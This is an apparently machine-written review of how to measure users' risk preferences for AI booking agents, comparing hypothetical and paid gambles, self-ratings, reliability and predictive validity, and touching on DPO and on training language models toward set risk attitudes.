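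These estimates are probably too steep because of the order effect that Harrison and colleagues found. In their experiment, γ averaged 0.37 for the small list and 0.74 when people then saw a list with prizes ten times as large. When people saw only the larger list, γ averaged 0.57, so a little over half of the apparent increase came from prize size.

Holt and Laury then gave each of 168 students just one list. The average numbers of safe choices were:

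| Prizes | Paid | Imaginary |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 20 times as large | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Real payment made almost no difference when prizes were small, but people made one more safe choice when large prizes were real. Near the middle of this list, one extra safe choice corresponds to an increase of nearly 0.3 in γ, which measures risk aversion. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, lowers the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between $100 and $25 from $56.25 to about $52.50.

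Carelessness can't explain much of this difference. Random answers to the list include five safe choices on average, so careless answers would make the unpaid group look bolder. But about 59% of the answers would have to be random to lower the average from 6.7 to 5.7. In the 2002 experiment, only 8% to 10% of people switched back to the safe option when the payoffs were imaginary, far fewer than if that many answers had been random. People seem to underestimate how cautious they will be when a lot of money is at stake.

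### Investors, professionals and students

Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) compared choices with and without real payoffs in an online experiment with 821 private investors, 244 professional investors and 415 students. Everyone did four tasks: Holt and Laury's list, a choice from six coin flips, an investment task, and a series of four choices that narrowed down a certainty equivalent. One group received a fixed fee, and the other received the same fee plus the earnings from one randomly selected task.

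Payment made no significant difference in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Both exceptions were on Holt and Laury's list, where paid students and professionals were more cautious by a little less than half a row. Six months later, 213 of the students repeated the four tasks with the payment rule reversed, and their average choices did not differ significantly on any of them.

Payment didn't make people more careful either. Paid participants spent longer on the experiment, but only because they had to read the payment rules. They were no less likely to drop out, and their answers were no more consistent across tasks. On Holt and Laury's list, about 7% of the students and professionals and 23% of the private investors switched more than once, and payment had no significant effect on these rates.

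The experiment can't rule out modest differences, especially among professionals. In that group, it had a 90% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least 0.42 standard deviations, and the difference on Holt and Laury's list was 0.27. Hackethal and colleagues also limit their conclusion to small and moderate stakes. Within those limits, the results are encouraging for developers, because private investors were more cautious than professionals on every task, whether or not they were paid. Hypothetical choices therefore preserved at least this difference between the groups.

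### A result in the opposite direction

Hypothetical bias can make people look more cautious rather than bolder. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, in *Risk attitude elicitation using a multi-lottery choice task*, found that students took more risk when paid. The 786 participants chose one of ten options from each of four sets. The safest option was a certain €1, and the others offered a chance of a larger prize and otherwise nothing. As the chance fell, the prize and the expected value rose. One set, for example, included a 50% chance of €3 and a 40% chance of €4. The median choice was a 50% chance in the unpaid condition and a 40% chance in the paid one.

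The difference was statistically significant but small. When different students answered under each condition, the estimated risk aversion coefficient γ was 0.665 without payment and 0.621 with it. Those values imply that a coin flip between $100 and $25 is worth as much to them as a guaranteed $54.15 and $54.71, respectively.

Noise may explain some of this. In that comparison, the unpaid answers were more spread out and changed less when the rewards for taking risk increased. Someone choosing at random would pick a 55% chance on average, so careless answers make people look more cautious in this task. On Holt and Laury's list, careless answers would have made the unpaid group look bolder. A developer therefore can't correct for hypothetical bias by making every user's estimate a little more cautious, because the size and direction of the correction depend on the questions.

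### Outside the laboratory

Researchers in poor areas have practical reasons to avoid paying participants. Carrying cash can be dangerous, and paying people according to luck can cause resentment. In *To pay or not to pay*, Brañas-Garza, Estepa-Mohedano and colleagues (2021) tested whether researchers could do without payment. They shortened Holt and Laury's list to five rows and gave it to parents in rural Nigeria and in a mostly urban part of Honduras. One group knew that everyone would be paid, another that one person in ten would be, and a third that nobody would be. The groups did not differ in consistency, number of safe choices or response time.

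Brañas-Garza and colleagues also ran the experiment with students in Spain. Those certain to be paid averaged 2.85 safe choices, and those with imaginary prizes averaged 2.77. The group with a one-in-ten chance of payment averaged only 2.33, although this difference was not significant in the main analysis. If the difference is real, a small chance of payment may be worse than no chance for measuring risk attitude.

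Brañas-Garza and colleagues describe mixed results from other field studies. Sarah Jacobson and Ragan Petrie found that Rwandan adults showed the same risk attitudes in real and hypothetical choices, and Charles Bellemare and Bruce Shearer found no difference between the two for Canadian tree-planters. But Gary Charness and Angelino Viceisza found that women in a Senegalese farming population said they were more willing to take risks than they were in paid tasks. The women had answered a general hypothetical question about risk, so the difference may come from the type of question rather than the lack of payment. Hans Binswanger found that farmers in India became more cautious as the stakes rose, which fits Holt and Laury's result.

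Hypothetical bias is often much larger when people name a price. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites two reviews of studies that asked people what they would pay for things such as environmental protection. One found that people overstated the amount by 35% on average, and the other by 200%. If the same applied to flights, a traveller who would actually pay $40 to make a ticket refundable might say $54 or $120 in a questionnaire. People may exaggerate less about purchases for themselves, but asking them to choose between two tickets at stated prices still seems safer than asking them to name a price.

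### When equal averages are misleading

Fitzgerald argues that a new wording or interface may affect paid and unpaid users differently, even if the two groups give the same answers on average. Equal averages therefore don't show that unpaid users are good enough for testing the change.

Imagine that a developer tests two ways of describing a refundable ticket and counts how many people choose it.

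| Wording | Imaginary purchase | Real purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 50% |
| New | 60% | 50% |

If equal numbers of people see each wording, the overall share is 50% for both kinds of purchase, so a test of the overall average would show no hypothetical bias. Yet the new wording raises the share by 20 percentage points when the purchase is imaginary and has no effect when it is real.

Fitzgerald expresses this with a formula for the outcome Y:

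Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S)

Here D is 1 for the new wording and 0 for the old, and S is 1 for an imaginary purchase and 0 for a real one. The wording's effect is β₁ when the purchase is real and β₁ + β₃ when it is imaginary, so β₃ is the bias that matters for comparing wordings. Comparing only the overall averages for imaginary and real purchases gives β₂ + β₃ × (the share of people who see the new wording). In the example, β₂ is −10 points, β₃ is 20 and half of people see the new wording, so the result is −10 + 0.5 × 20 = 0.

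In Holt and Laury's later experiment, for example, multiplying the prizes by 20 added an average of 1.0 safe choices when people were paid and 0.1 when they weren't, so β₃ is −0.9. Researchers who tested only the small prizes would have missed this interaction, because they would have compared averages of 5.7 and 5.6 safe choices.

Real payment can also change how people treat gains and losses. *Further Reflections on Prospect Theory* (Laury and Holt, 2005) used two versions of a price list, one with gains and one with losses of the same size. Participants in the paid condition had earned about $43 in earlier tasks, so they had money to lose. When the outcomes were imaginary, more than half of the people who avoided risk over gains sought it over losses. With real money, the most common pattern was to avoid risk in both, although people were still less cautious about losses than about gains.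 A developer who studied only imaginary choices would overestimate how many users switch from avoiding risk to seeking it when they face a loss.

Payment can also affect comparisons between users. In *Bias and brains*, Taylor (2013) found no significant average difference between real and imaginary choices. But people who did better on a short reasoning test were less averse to risk than others only when the choices were imaginary. Taylor suggests they may treat imaginary gambles as puzzles and look for the higher expected value. An agent that trusted their answers might take risks that these users would refuse with their own money.

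Fitzgerald's re-analyses of three earlier experiments provide weaker evidence that such differences are common. In the first, people dividing €5 between themselves and someone else gave away about 9 percentage points more when the money was imaginary. The effect of describing the decision as giving rather than taking seemed to differ by more than that between real and imaginary money, but the estimate was very imprecise. In the second, people were 18 percentage points more likely to buy yogurt when the purchase was imaginary, but the effect of showing the products in virtual reality did not differ significantly between real and imaginary purchases. In the third, an arbitrary number influenced people's guesses almost equally whether the stakes were real or imaginary.

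The logical point holds even if large differences are rare. Fitzgerald also cites an experiment in which offering to donate to charity if people got vaccinated made them less likely to say they would get vaccinated, but more likely to do it. A developer choosing between two interfaces should therefore test both with at least some real decisions. A developer who has already chosen a questionnaire and only wants to know how cautious users are on average can just compare the paid and unpaid averages.

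### Paid does not mean consequential

The size of the stakes may explain much of why Hackethal and colleagues disagree with Holt and Laury. In row 6 of the list they gave investors, Hackethal and colleagues made the safe option worth €6.12 less in expected value. But the computer first picked one of four tasks and then, if it picked the list, one of ten rows. With equal chances at each stage, row 6 had a 1 in 40 chance of counting, so the safe choice cost about €0.15 on average. For students, whose prizes were a quarter as large, it cost about €0.04. In Holt and Laury's experiment, the same choice cost about $1 at 20 times the original prizes and $4.60 at 90 times.

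Small payments are therefore no substitute for large ones. In Holt and Laury's later experiment, people averaged 5.7 safe choices when the prizes were large but imaginary or small but real, and 6.7 when they were large and real. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* concludes from Holt and Laury's earlier results that neither questionnaires nor low-paid choices predict high-paid ones well. A developer who pays participants a few dollars could still underestimate how cautious users will be about a $300 ticket.

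Users setting up an AI agent usually aren't paid to answer its questions, but their answers may still have real consequences. If the agent will use the answers to book flights, a careless one could cost the user far more than the 15 cents in the investors' experiment. The choices in Ellis and Huang's study affected people's pay in a similarly indirect way. Experiments that compare choices for cash with choices that have no consequences may therefore overstate the hypothetical bias in an agent's questionnaire. This depends on users believing that the agent will act on their answers, and having enough experience of similar decisions to predict how they would feel about the outcome.

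### How much would real payment fix?

For small sums, Clatterbuck and colleagues' objection to gambles is much stronger than their objection to imaginary choices. In the experiment with investors and students, paying participants changed the average answer on Holt and Laury's list by less than half a row and didn't reduce confusion or make people think longer. Oprea's participants could earn money from their valuations, yet many still made mistakes when there was no risk.

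Even very large payments don't reliably remove biases. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) offered people more than a month's income for correct answers in four classic tests of bias, such as whether an arbitrary number influences a guess, and found hardly any improvement. Larger payments may even strengthen the common consequence effect, also called the Allais paradox. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko) reviewed 83 experiments and found that the effect was fragile, but likely to appear when the payoffs were large and hypothetical. The lack of payment could explain this, but the size of the sums seems to matter too. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) found that people departed further from expected utility theory as the incentives increased.

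For larger sums, the two objections matter about equally. In Holt and Laury's later experiment, imaginary choices at 20 times the original prizes understated γ by nearly 0.3, about as much as Enke and Shubatt's estimate changed depending on whether the gamble or the sure payment had the higher expected value. A developer can reduce the distortions that come from gambles by balancing the questions and modelling the noise, but can measure how much more cautious a user becomes when the money is real only by observing some real decisions about sums that matter to the user.

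## Do different tests agree about a person, and do they predict what the person does?

The experiments on real and imaginary prizes mostly compared group averages, but an agent has to know how one user differs from another. A questionnaire can get the average right and still confuse cautious users with bold ones. Researchers check for this using three criteria. Reliability is how similar a person's results are when they repeat a measure. Convergent validity is how closely different measures of the same trait agree about the same people. Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts what people do. A price list given to airline customers would meet all three if travellers gave similar answers a month later, if other tests ranked them in the same order, and if those with cautious answers bought more refundable tickets.

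### How repeatable are the answers?

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest body of evidence in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They pooled 33 long-running surveys that together had 358 measures of risk attitude and 579,114 respondents, and sorted the measures into three kinds.

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same kind |
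|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness | How willing someone is to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | How often someone drank alcohol in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choice tasks | Choices between gambles | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The 0.25 figure for choice tasks covers both hypothetical and paid ones, along with games such as pumping up a simulated balloon. Choice tasks supplied only about 2% of the correlations between repeated tests, because few surveys repeat them.

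A reliability of 0.25 means that a quarter of the variation in people's scores comes from real differences between them and three quarters from random error. If one user makes six safe choices on a price list and another makes four, the developer's best guess of the real difference between them is 0.25 × 2, or half a choice. If the list were as reliable as a self-rating, the best guess would be 1.2 choices.

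Reliability also determines how often a test ranks two users correctly. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that two randomly chosen users keep the same order when they immediately repeat a test is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the reliability. This gives 58% for choice tasks and 71% for self-ratings, while tossing a coin would give 50%. The chance that a single test puts the two users in their true order is somewhat better, at 67% for choice tasks and 79% for self-ratings, because only one set of scores contains errors.

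Reliability also varies within each kind of measure. Choice tasks about investment had a reliability of 0.33, and those about insurance had 0.21. Reports of how often people smoke had a reliability of 0.91, but reports of unethical behaviour had only 0.18, so asking people what they usually do isn't always reliable.

Other studies also find that self-ratings are more stable, though the size of the gap varies. In the review *Risk Preference* (2018), Mata, Frey and colleagues estimated that scores five years apart correlate at about 0.2 for choices between gambles and 0.5 for self-ratings. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues retested 109 people after six months and found average correlations of 0.46 for choice tasks and 0.68 for self-ratings.

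Repetition can make choice tasks more reliable. If the errors are independent, averaging five tasks with a reliability of 0.25 each gives a reliability of 5 × 0.25/(1 + 4 × 0.25), or about 0.63, roughly that of a typical self-rating. But most of the choice tasks in Bagaïni and colleagues' data already combined several choices, so the developer would need five whole tasks rather than five questions to reach that reliability.

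### Do different tests pick out the same people?

Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 across all pairs of measures. Measures of different kinds agreed even less. Choice tasks had an average correlation of 0.15 with self-rated willingness and 0.02 with the reported frequency of risky acts. At a correlation of 0.15, a choice task and a self-rating would put two randomly chosen users in the same order about 55% of the time.

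Self-ratings also correlated only weakly with the reported frequency of risky behavior. The average correlation was 0.06, lower than that between self-ratings and choice tasks. This is partly because many of the pairs of measures covered different areas of life, such as willingness to take risks at work and the number of cigarettes smoked. Frequency also depends on opportunity, since people without a car can't drive recklessly.

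Surveys usually include only a few measures, so Frey and colleagues gave 39 of them to the same 1,507 adults, aged 20 to 36, in day-long sessions in Basel and Berlin. The nine scores from choice tasks correlated 0.08 on average with one another and 0.06 with self-ratings. The self-ratings correlated 0.20 on average with one another, although they covered subjects as different as gambling and sport.

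Mata and colleagues also describe a study by Andreas Pedroni and colleagues that looked more closely at six of the paid tasks these people had done. Whether people appeared cautious depended on the task. Compared with someone who cares only about expected value, everyone was averse to risk in a balloon-pumping game, but only 21% were in a card game. Only 13% of people were classified the same way in all six tasks, compared with about 9% if the results were randomly shuffled.

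People's rank order was hardly more consistent across tasks, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.34. The highest correlation was between Holt and Laury's list and another set of price lists, which suggests that tasks with similar formats give more consistent results. Fitting prospect theory to the choices didn't help, because people's estimated parameters also changed from task to task.

Frey and colleagues then used factor analysis to test whether the 39 measures had anything in common. They were looking for a small number of underlying scores that could explain why people who score high on one measure also score high on others. Intelligence researchers use the same method to find a general factor behind many kinds of mental test.

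They did find a general factor of risk preference. It was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months, and it explained a good deal of the variation in self-ratings and in reported risky acts, such as smoking. But it explained little or none of the variation in the choice tasks. Choices between gambles had a separate, less stable factor. A user's answers to one set of gambles may therefore help predict their answers to another set, but may reveal very little about their general willingness to take risks.

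### Is the disagreement only measurement error?

Two noisy tests can't agree closely even if they measure exactly the same thing. If the errors are independent, the observed correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Two tests with a reliability of 0.25 therefore can't have a correlation above 0.25 on average. The correlation of 0.20 that Bagaïni and colleagues found between choice tasks is close to that maximum. Dividing 0.20 by 0.25 gives a true correlation of 0.8. The same correction raises the correlation between choice tasks and self-ratings from 0.15 to about 0.38, but the correlation between choice tasks and reported frequency only from 0.02 to 0.05. These figures are rough because they combine averages from different surveys, but they suggest that measurement error hides much of the agreement among choice tasks and little of their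 agreement with other measures.

Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, tested this with 4,282 Dutch adults. Participants did four kinds of paid task, three of them price lists, and rated their willingness to take risks in general and in finance, work and health. They did most tasks in two versions and gave each rating twice. Researchers can compare the two scores to estimate how much of each is error, provided the errors in one are unrelated to those in the other.

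| Measures compared | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Price lists with one another | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Self-ratings with one another | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| Paid tasks with self-ratings | 0.07 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

This is a strong reason to repeat each measure. A developer who compared two price lists without correcting for error might conclude that people have no consistent attitude to gambles, even though the lists largely agree. The correction increased agreement between the gambles and the self-ratings much less, so these seem to measure partly different things.

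The corrected figures could still be too high. The method removes only errors that differ between the two versions. If a participant is drawn towards the middle of every price list, or misunderstands all of them in the same way, the mistake stays in the estimate of their risk attitude. Participants also completed all the price lists in one session, so a passing mood would look like a lasting preference.

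Frey and colleagues also corrected their correlations for error. The correlations rose substantially, but the gap between choice tasks and self-reports remained. Some choice tasks were so unreliable that the corrected figures became implausibly large, and Frey and colleagues didn't use the corrected figures for further analysis.

Bagaïni and colleagues seem to contradict Bokern and colleagues. They found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether both measures covered the same area of life explained 11.2%, and whether they were of the same kind explained 7.5%. They conclude that poor reliability is not the main reason for the low agreement.

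The two findings are about different questions. The 1% figure concerns why some pairs of measures agree better than others, not how well a given pair would agree without error. Error reduces every correlation in proportion to the correlation's size, so it makes little difference when two measures are barely related. For example, if the true correlation is 0.05, the observed one will be about 0.01 with two unreliable tests and 0.03 with two better ones. Removing the error would show that two price lists agree, but the correlation between a price list and someone's drinking habits would still be low.

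### Does a self-rating predict what people do?

A repeatable measure can still be useless for predicting behaviour. The best-known evidence that self-ratings can predict behaviour comes from *Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009), which used a survey of 22,019 people in Germany. One question asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they were to take risks in general. Five more asked about driving, finance, sport and leisure, work, and health.

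To check whether the general question was related to real choices, Dohmen and colleagues put it to another 450 people, who then filled in a 20-row price list like the one described earlier. Each row offered a choice between a 50% chance of €300 and a sure payment, which rose from row to row. Each person had a one in seven chance of being paid for one of their choices. People who rated themselves as more willing to take risks wanted a higher sure payment before they would give up the gamble, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, height, income and many other characteristics.

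In the main survey, the general rating was related to all four risky behaviours that Dohmen and colleagues examined: owning shares, playing sport, being self-employed and smoking. The rating for the matching area of life predicted these behaviours better. The table shows how much more common each behaviour was when that rating was one standard deviation higher.

| Self-rating | Behaviour | Relative increase |
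|---|---|---|
| Finance | Owning shares | 34% |
| Sport and leisure | Playing sport | 22% |
| Work | Being self-employed | 43% |
| Health | Smoking | 20% |

The survey also included the hypothetical question about investing a €100,000 windfall in an asset that might double or halve in value. The answers were strongly related to owning shares, but not to smoking or self-employment. An imaginary choice can therefore predict behaviour when the two are similar. Choices between imaginary itineraries might likewise predict a traveller's bookings better than choices between gambles for money, though Dohmen and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

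### Do choice tasks predict investing, insurance, health or work?

Dohmen and colleagues relied on what people said about their own behaviour. Bokern and colleagues could check official records of their participants' savings, investments, debts and self-employment. They also asked how well people followed advice on social distancing and handwashing during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Each of the four self-ratings was related to at least six of these seven outcomes, while each of the four paid tasks was related to at most three. About 30% of participants lived in households that owned shares or bonds. That figure was 11 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in self-rated willingness to take financial risks, but only 1 or 2 points higher for each standard deviation increase in risk-taking in the paid tasks, too little to distinguish from zero. The paid tasks did best on social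 distancing, but all four were only weakly related to it.

These results already include the correction for measurement error, which strengthened existing relationships but rarely revealed new ones. Error may therefore explain why price lists seem to disagree with one another, but it doesn't explain why they fail to predict behaviour. Lack of payment can't be the reason either, because the tasks paid one participant in five up to €186.

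Confusion might partly explain the paid tasks' weak links to behaviour. Bokern and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 1,114 people who made no detectable mistakes and said the instructions were completely clear. In this group, three of the four paid tasks were related to owning investments, with differences of 5 to 10 percentage points, compared with 13 for the financial self-rating. Bokern and colleagues play this down because the tasks did no better on most other outcomes. The controls they list for this group also leave out income and wealth, and that omission might account for some of the change. Still, the result suggests that gambles might predict behaviour better among users who understand them well.

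Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Do Measures of Risk Attitude in the Laboratory Predict Behavior under Risk*, found that none of five tests of risk attitude, including self-ratings, was related to participants' real insurance, investments or employment. Each of 1,122 Dutch adults took one of the tests: self-ratings, an investment task, a choice from an ordered set, Holt and Laury's list or a more complicated pair of lists. Everyone then made three more decisions in the experiment, about a portfolio, insurance and a mortgage. The tests were related to these decisions, and the simpler tests did better than the complicated ones.

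The failure of the self-ratings is surprising after the German and Dutch results. Each test had only about 220 participants, so Charness and colleagues could easily have missed a modest relationship. Their findings fit the idea that gambles predict other experimental decisions better than they predict everyday ones. A developer who tests an agent on further gambles may therefore overestimate how well it will serve its users.

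Other studies have found relationships with some behaviours but not others. Charness and colleagues cite two in which people who were more averse to risk on Holt and Laury's list were less likely to smoke, drink heavily or go without a seat belt. In a study of children and adolescents by Matthias Sutter and colleagues, risk aversion was related to body mass index but not to smoking, drinking, saving or conduct at school. Bokern and colleagues describe two studies that used several methods, including self-ratings. No method was related to more than two of eight behaviours in a British study of 661 people, or to more than three of eleven in a study of 760 rural households in Thailand.

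Self-ratings thus predict what people do better, mainly in the larger samples, but even there they are weak predictors for any one person. In Bokern and colleagues' data, someone whose willingness to take financial risks is one standard deviation above average has roughly a 41% chance of owning investments, so a developer who assumed that such a user was an investor would be wrong more often than right.

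### What self-ratings leave out

Self-ratings may succeed partly because people describe what they already do. Bokern and colleagues took the financial records from January 2020 and asked for the ratings in May and June, so some people may have called themselves risk-takers because they already owned shares. Frey and colleagues think people answer such questions by recalling episodes from their lives, and they see this as a strength because it bases the rating on real experience. Relying on these ratings seems reasonable when an agent books the sort of trips its user has often taken, but less so when the user has never faced the decision before.

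The agreement among self-ratings could also come from a distorted self-image that affects every answer. Frey and colleagues reply with evidence on impulsivity, a related trait. Descriptions by people who knew someone correlated at about 0.5 with that person's self-reports, but only at about 0.1 with the person's results on behavioural tasks. Self-ratings therefore partly reflect something that others can see too.

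Ratings are also hard to compare between people. Mata and colleagues point out that someone may judge their willingness to take risks against others of their own age, so a 7 from a 70-year-old may not mean the same as a 7 from a 20-year-old. People may also disagree about how dangerous an activity is. A driver who thinks speeding is safe could do it often and still give themselves a low rating. Choices between gambles avoid this problem by stating the probabilities.

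For an agent, the most practical limitation of a self-rating is that it has no units. Two users who both answer 7 might accept very different chances of missing a connection, and their answers don't show how much extra either would pay for a refundable ticket. Bokern and colleagues acknowledge that self-ratings don't provide the numerical estimates that economists get from gambles. A γ calculated from a price list is such an estimate, but the evidence on reliability suggests that much of its precision is false.

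### One attitude to risk or several?

People's willingness to take risks also varies between areas of life. In Dohmen and colleagues' survey, ratings for different areas typically correlated at about 0.5. At that level, whichever of two users is more willing to take risks at work is also more willing to take them in sport about two thirds of the time. A single underlying score explained about 60% of the variation in the six ratings.

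Some of the remaining variation is error. Bokern and colleagues found that the correlation between willingness to take risks in general and willingness to take financial risks rose from 0.62 to 0.94 after correcting for it, so these two questions measure almost the same thing. But the correlation between general willingness and willingness to take risks with one's health rose only from 0.35 to 0.53. Frey and colleagues similarly found that a general factor accounted for 61% of the variation their model explained, and that factors for specific areas, such as health, finance and traffic, accounted for the rest. But the whole model explained only 31% of the variation in the measures, so most of the variation reflected neither a general attitude to risk nor an attitude to one of these areas.

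A developer should therefore ask about the kind of risk that the agent will handle. For an agent that books travel, it isn't obvious which existing question comes closest. Bagaïni and colleagues sorted their 358 measures into 14 areas, including driving, insurance, investment and recreation, but none was about booking travel. A traveller who dreads missing a connection may be bold with investments, and a developer can't learn from these surveys how common that is.

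## Why do developers collect these data anyway?

People's choices between gambles are less repeatable than their self-ratings and usually predict their behavior less well. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise developers not to rely on choices between imaginary gambles, but expect some to do so anyway, either to reuse their existing learning tools or because these data are the easiest to get. Both reasons are sensible, but many of the advantages of these data aren't specific to gambles.

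### Data that fit the tools

A choice between two gambles already has the form that preference models learn from, so a developer can use existing software without converting the answers. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that someone first has to code past behaviour in a way the algorithm can use, which is easy for moves in a board game but harder for complicated social and economic behaviour.

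The developer also needs to know which option the person rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method of training language models on comparisons, shows why. It skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model itself. If a person chose A over B, training increases

σ(β[ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − ln(p(B)/p₀(B))])

Here p is the model's current probability of giving an answer, p₀ is its probability before training, β is a constant that the developer sets, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as in the logit rule. Suppose the model starts at 50% for each answer and training moves it to 80% for A and 20% for B. With β = 1, the expression rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Without a record of B, the developer couldn't calculate the second term.

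A purchase history often leaves out the options the buyer rejected. Suppose a traveller booked a journey that was certain to take 16 hours. If the site also offered a 40% chance of 8 hours and a 60% chance of 20, the booking suggests caution, because the risky journey was shorter on average. If the only other flight was certain to take 18 hours, the developer can't infer anything about the traveller's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that a system may assume the user considered alternatives they never looked at. With a questionnaire, the developer at least knows which options the user was shown.

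But pairs of real flights have the same form as pairs of gambles, and an agent that shows its user three flights can record the two the user turned down. Gambles therefore have a clear advantage over old receipts, but a much smaller one over an agent's own logs.

### Questions in any number

Real options differ in many ways at once. A flight with a tight connection may also be cheaper and leave earlier, so a developer who sees someone avoid it can't tell whether the risk was the reason. With invented gambles, the developer can raise a probability from 40% to 50% and keep the prizes the same. A computer can also generate thousands of these gambles.

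In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) built choices13k, a dataset that Enke and Shubatt later used to study complexity. They randomly generated 13,006 pairs of gambles and collected 242,879 judgements through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant judged 20 pairs and received $0.75, plus 10% of their winnings from one randomly selected pair. The researchers excluded anyone who chose the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time, because those participants may not have compared the options.

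These choices were paid rather than hypothetical, although most had no effect on anyone's pay. The fixed fee was less than 4 cents per judgement, or about $9,000 for the whole dataset, so cost is a weak reason to avoid small payments. Letting people play for $300, the price of a ticket, would cost much more.

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 9,831 of the pairs, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. The researchers trained neural networks to predict how often people would choose each gamble. They first forced the networks to follow a known theory, then gradually removed the restrictions. The table shows how often each model predicted the majority's choice on about 1,000 problems kept out of training.

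| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility theory, with the utility function learned from the data | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, with utilities and probability weights learned from the data | 82.3% |
| Blend of two utility functions and two sets of probability weights, depending on the gambles | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |

The dataset had to be large, because with only as much data as earlier experiments had provided, theories designed by people tended to predict better than the machine-learning models. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) later took a similar approach to two-player games, using more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 generated games.

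These results mostly concern the average choices of many people, whereas an agent serves one user. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the blended model to individual participants, its mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for a standard version of prospect theory. These are typical errors of about 24 and 25 percentage points, so the blended model predicted individuals only slightly better.

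Developers can generate more questions than users will answer. To make up for a shortage of human answers, Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST, a psychological model that combines expected values with simulated outcomes, to answer about 100,000 generated problems. They trained a network on those answers and then continued its training on human choices. With human data on only about 100 problems, the network's typical error in predicting the share of people who chose a gamble was 13 percentage points, compared with 20 for a network trained without the generated answers. With human data on more than 10,000 problems, both were off by about 10 points. Generated answers are therefore a useful substitute when human data are scarce, but a network trained only on them would learn only what BEAST already assumed.

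### No losses and no private records

Clatterbuck and colleagues note that imaginary choices avoid the ethical problem of making participants lose money. For example, a developer can ask how someone would feel about a 10% chance of losing $10,000. The developer also doesn't need bank statements or travel records, whereas Bokern and colleagues needed official data on savings and debts to find out what their participants did. Imaginary choices are especially useful for a new user with no history, or for a decision the user has never faced.

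But if the answers overstate a user's tolerance for risk, the agent may buy nonrefundable tickets the user would have refused, and the user will lose money. The privacy advantage may also be temporary. A new user may prefer answering ten questions to handing over years of booking records, but an agent that books all their travel will soon have a similar record.

### What the alternatives cost

| Source of data | Cost to the developer | Cost to the user |
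|---|---|---|
| Observed conduct | Getting access to records and reconstructing the alternatives | Loss of privacy, and a long wait for enough decisions |
| Paid choices | Payments that grow with the stakes | Time to answer many questions |
| Imaginary choices | Generating the questions | Time to answer many questions |
| One self-rating | Almost nothing | A few seconds |

Asking people about hypothetical choices is much faster than observing real ones. A traveller who books four trips a year would take five years to make 20 decisions, but could answer 20 questions in a few minutes. *Risky decision and happiness task* (2021), a dataset from a smartphone app, gives a rough idea of the pace. Its 47,067 unpaid participants made about 2.7 million choices in at least 6,000 hours, or about one every 8 seconds, including the time they spent rating their happiness. At that speed, 20 questions would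 take just under three minutes. People who want to book a flight may be less patient than people who chose to use the app.

Gambles, however, demand more of users than a single question does. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that price lists are demanding enough for some users to give up before the end, and that more precise preferences take more effort to collect. They would start by asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. A developer who only wants to tell cautious users from bold ones has little reason to ask about gambles as well. The extra questions make sense if the agent needs an amount, such as how many hours of travel a user would give up for certainty, and if that amount also applies to real trips.

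### Training language models without real users

Two studies from 2025 avoided the cost of collecting answers by using no real users. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, trained six open language models to show a particular attitude to risk when choosing between gambles. One of their sample questions offered equal chances of $100 and $200, or a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. To produce the training answers, they picked a utility function, calculated the expected utility of each gamble and used the logit rule to generate a choice. They used six functions, which ranged from strong aversion to risk to an extreme liking for it (γ = −5). Under the most risk-seeking function, a coin flip between $100 and $25 is worth as much as a certain payment of about $89.

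Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could choose the utility function by surveying the person or company that will use the model, but they didn't test this step. The formula was useful because it provided a known right answer. Putting up to 40 sample choices in a prompt didn't help the models match it, but after DPO training they agreed with it on 85% to 98% of new pairs. Because the formula's choices included noise, even a model using the exact utility function would have scored between 94% and just under 100%. With four gambles to choose from instead of two, the trained models scored 71% to 94%.

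To test whether the training carried over to other kinds of risk, Wang and colleagues used DOSPERT, an existing questionnaire about financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks. The models' answers changed most on financial risks and relatively little on the others. They attribute this to training on gambles for money. A travel agent trained in the same way might therefore become more careful about its user's money but not about missed connections.

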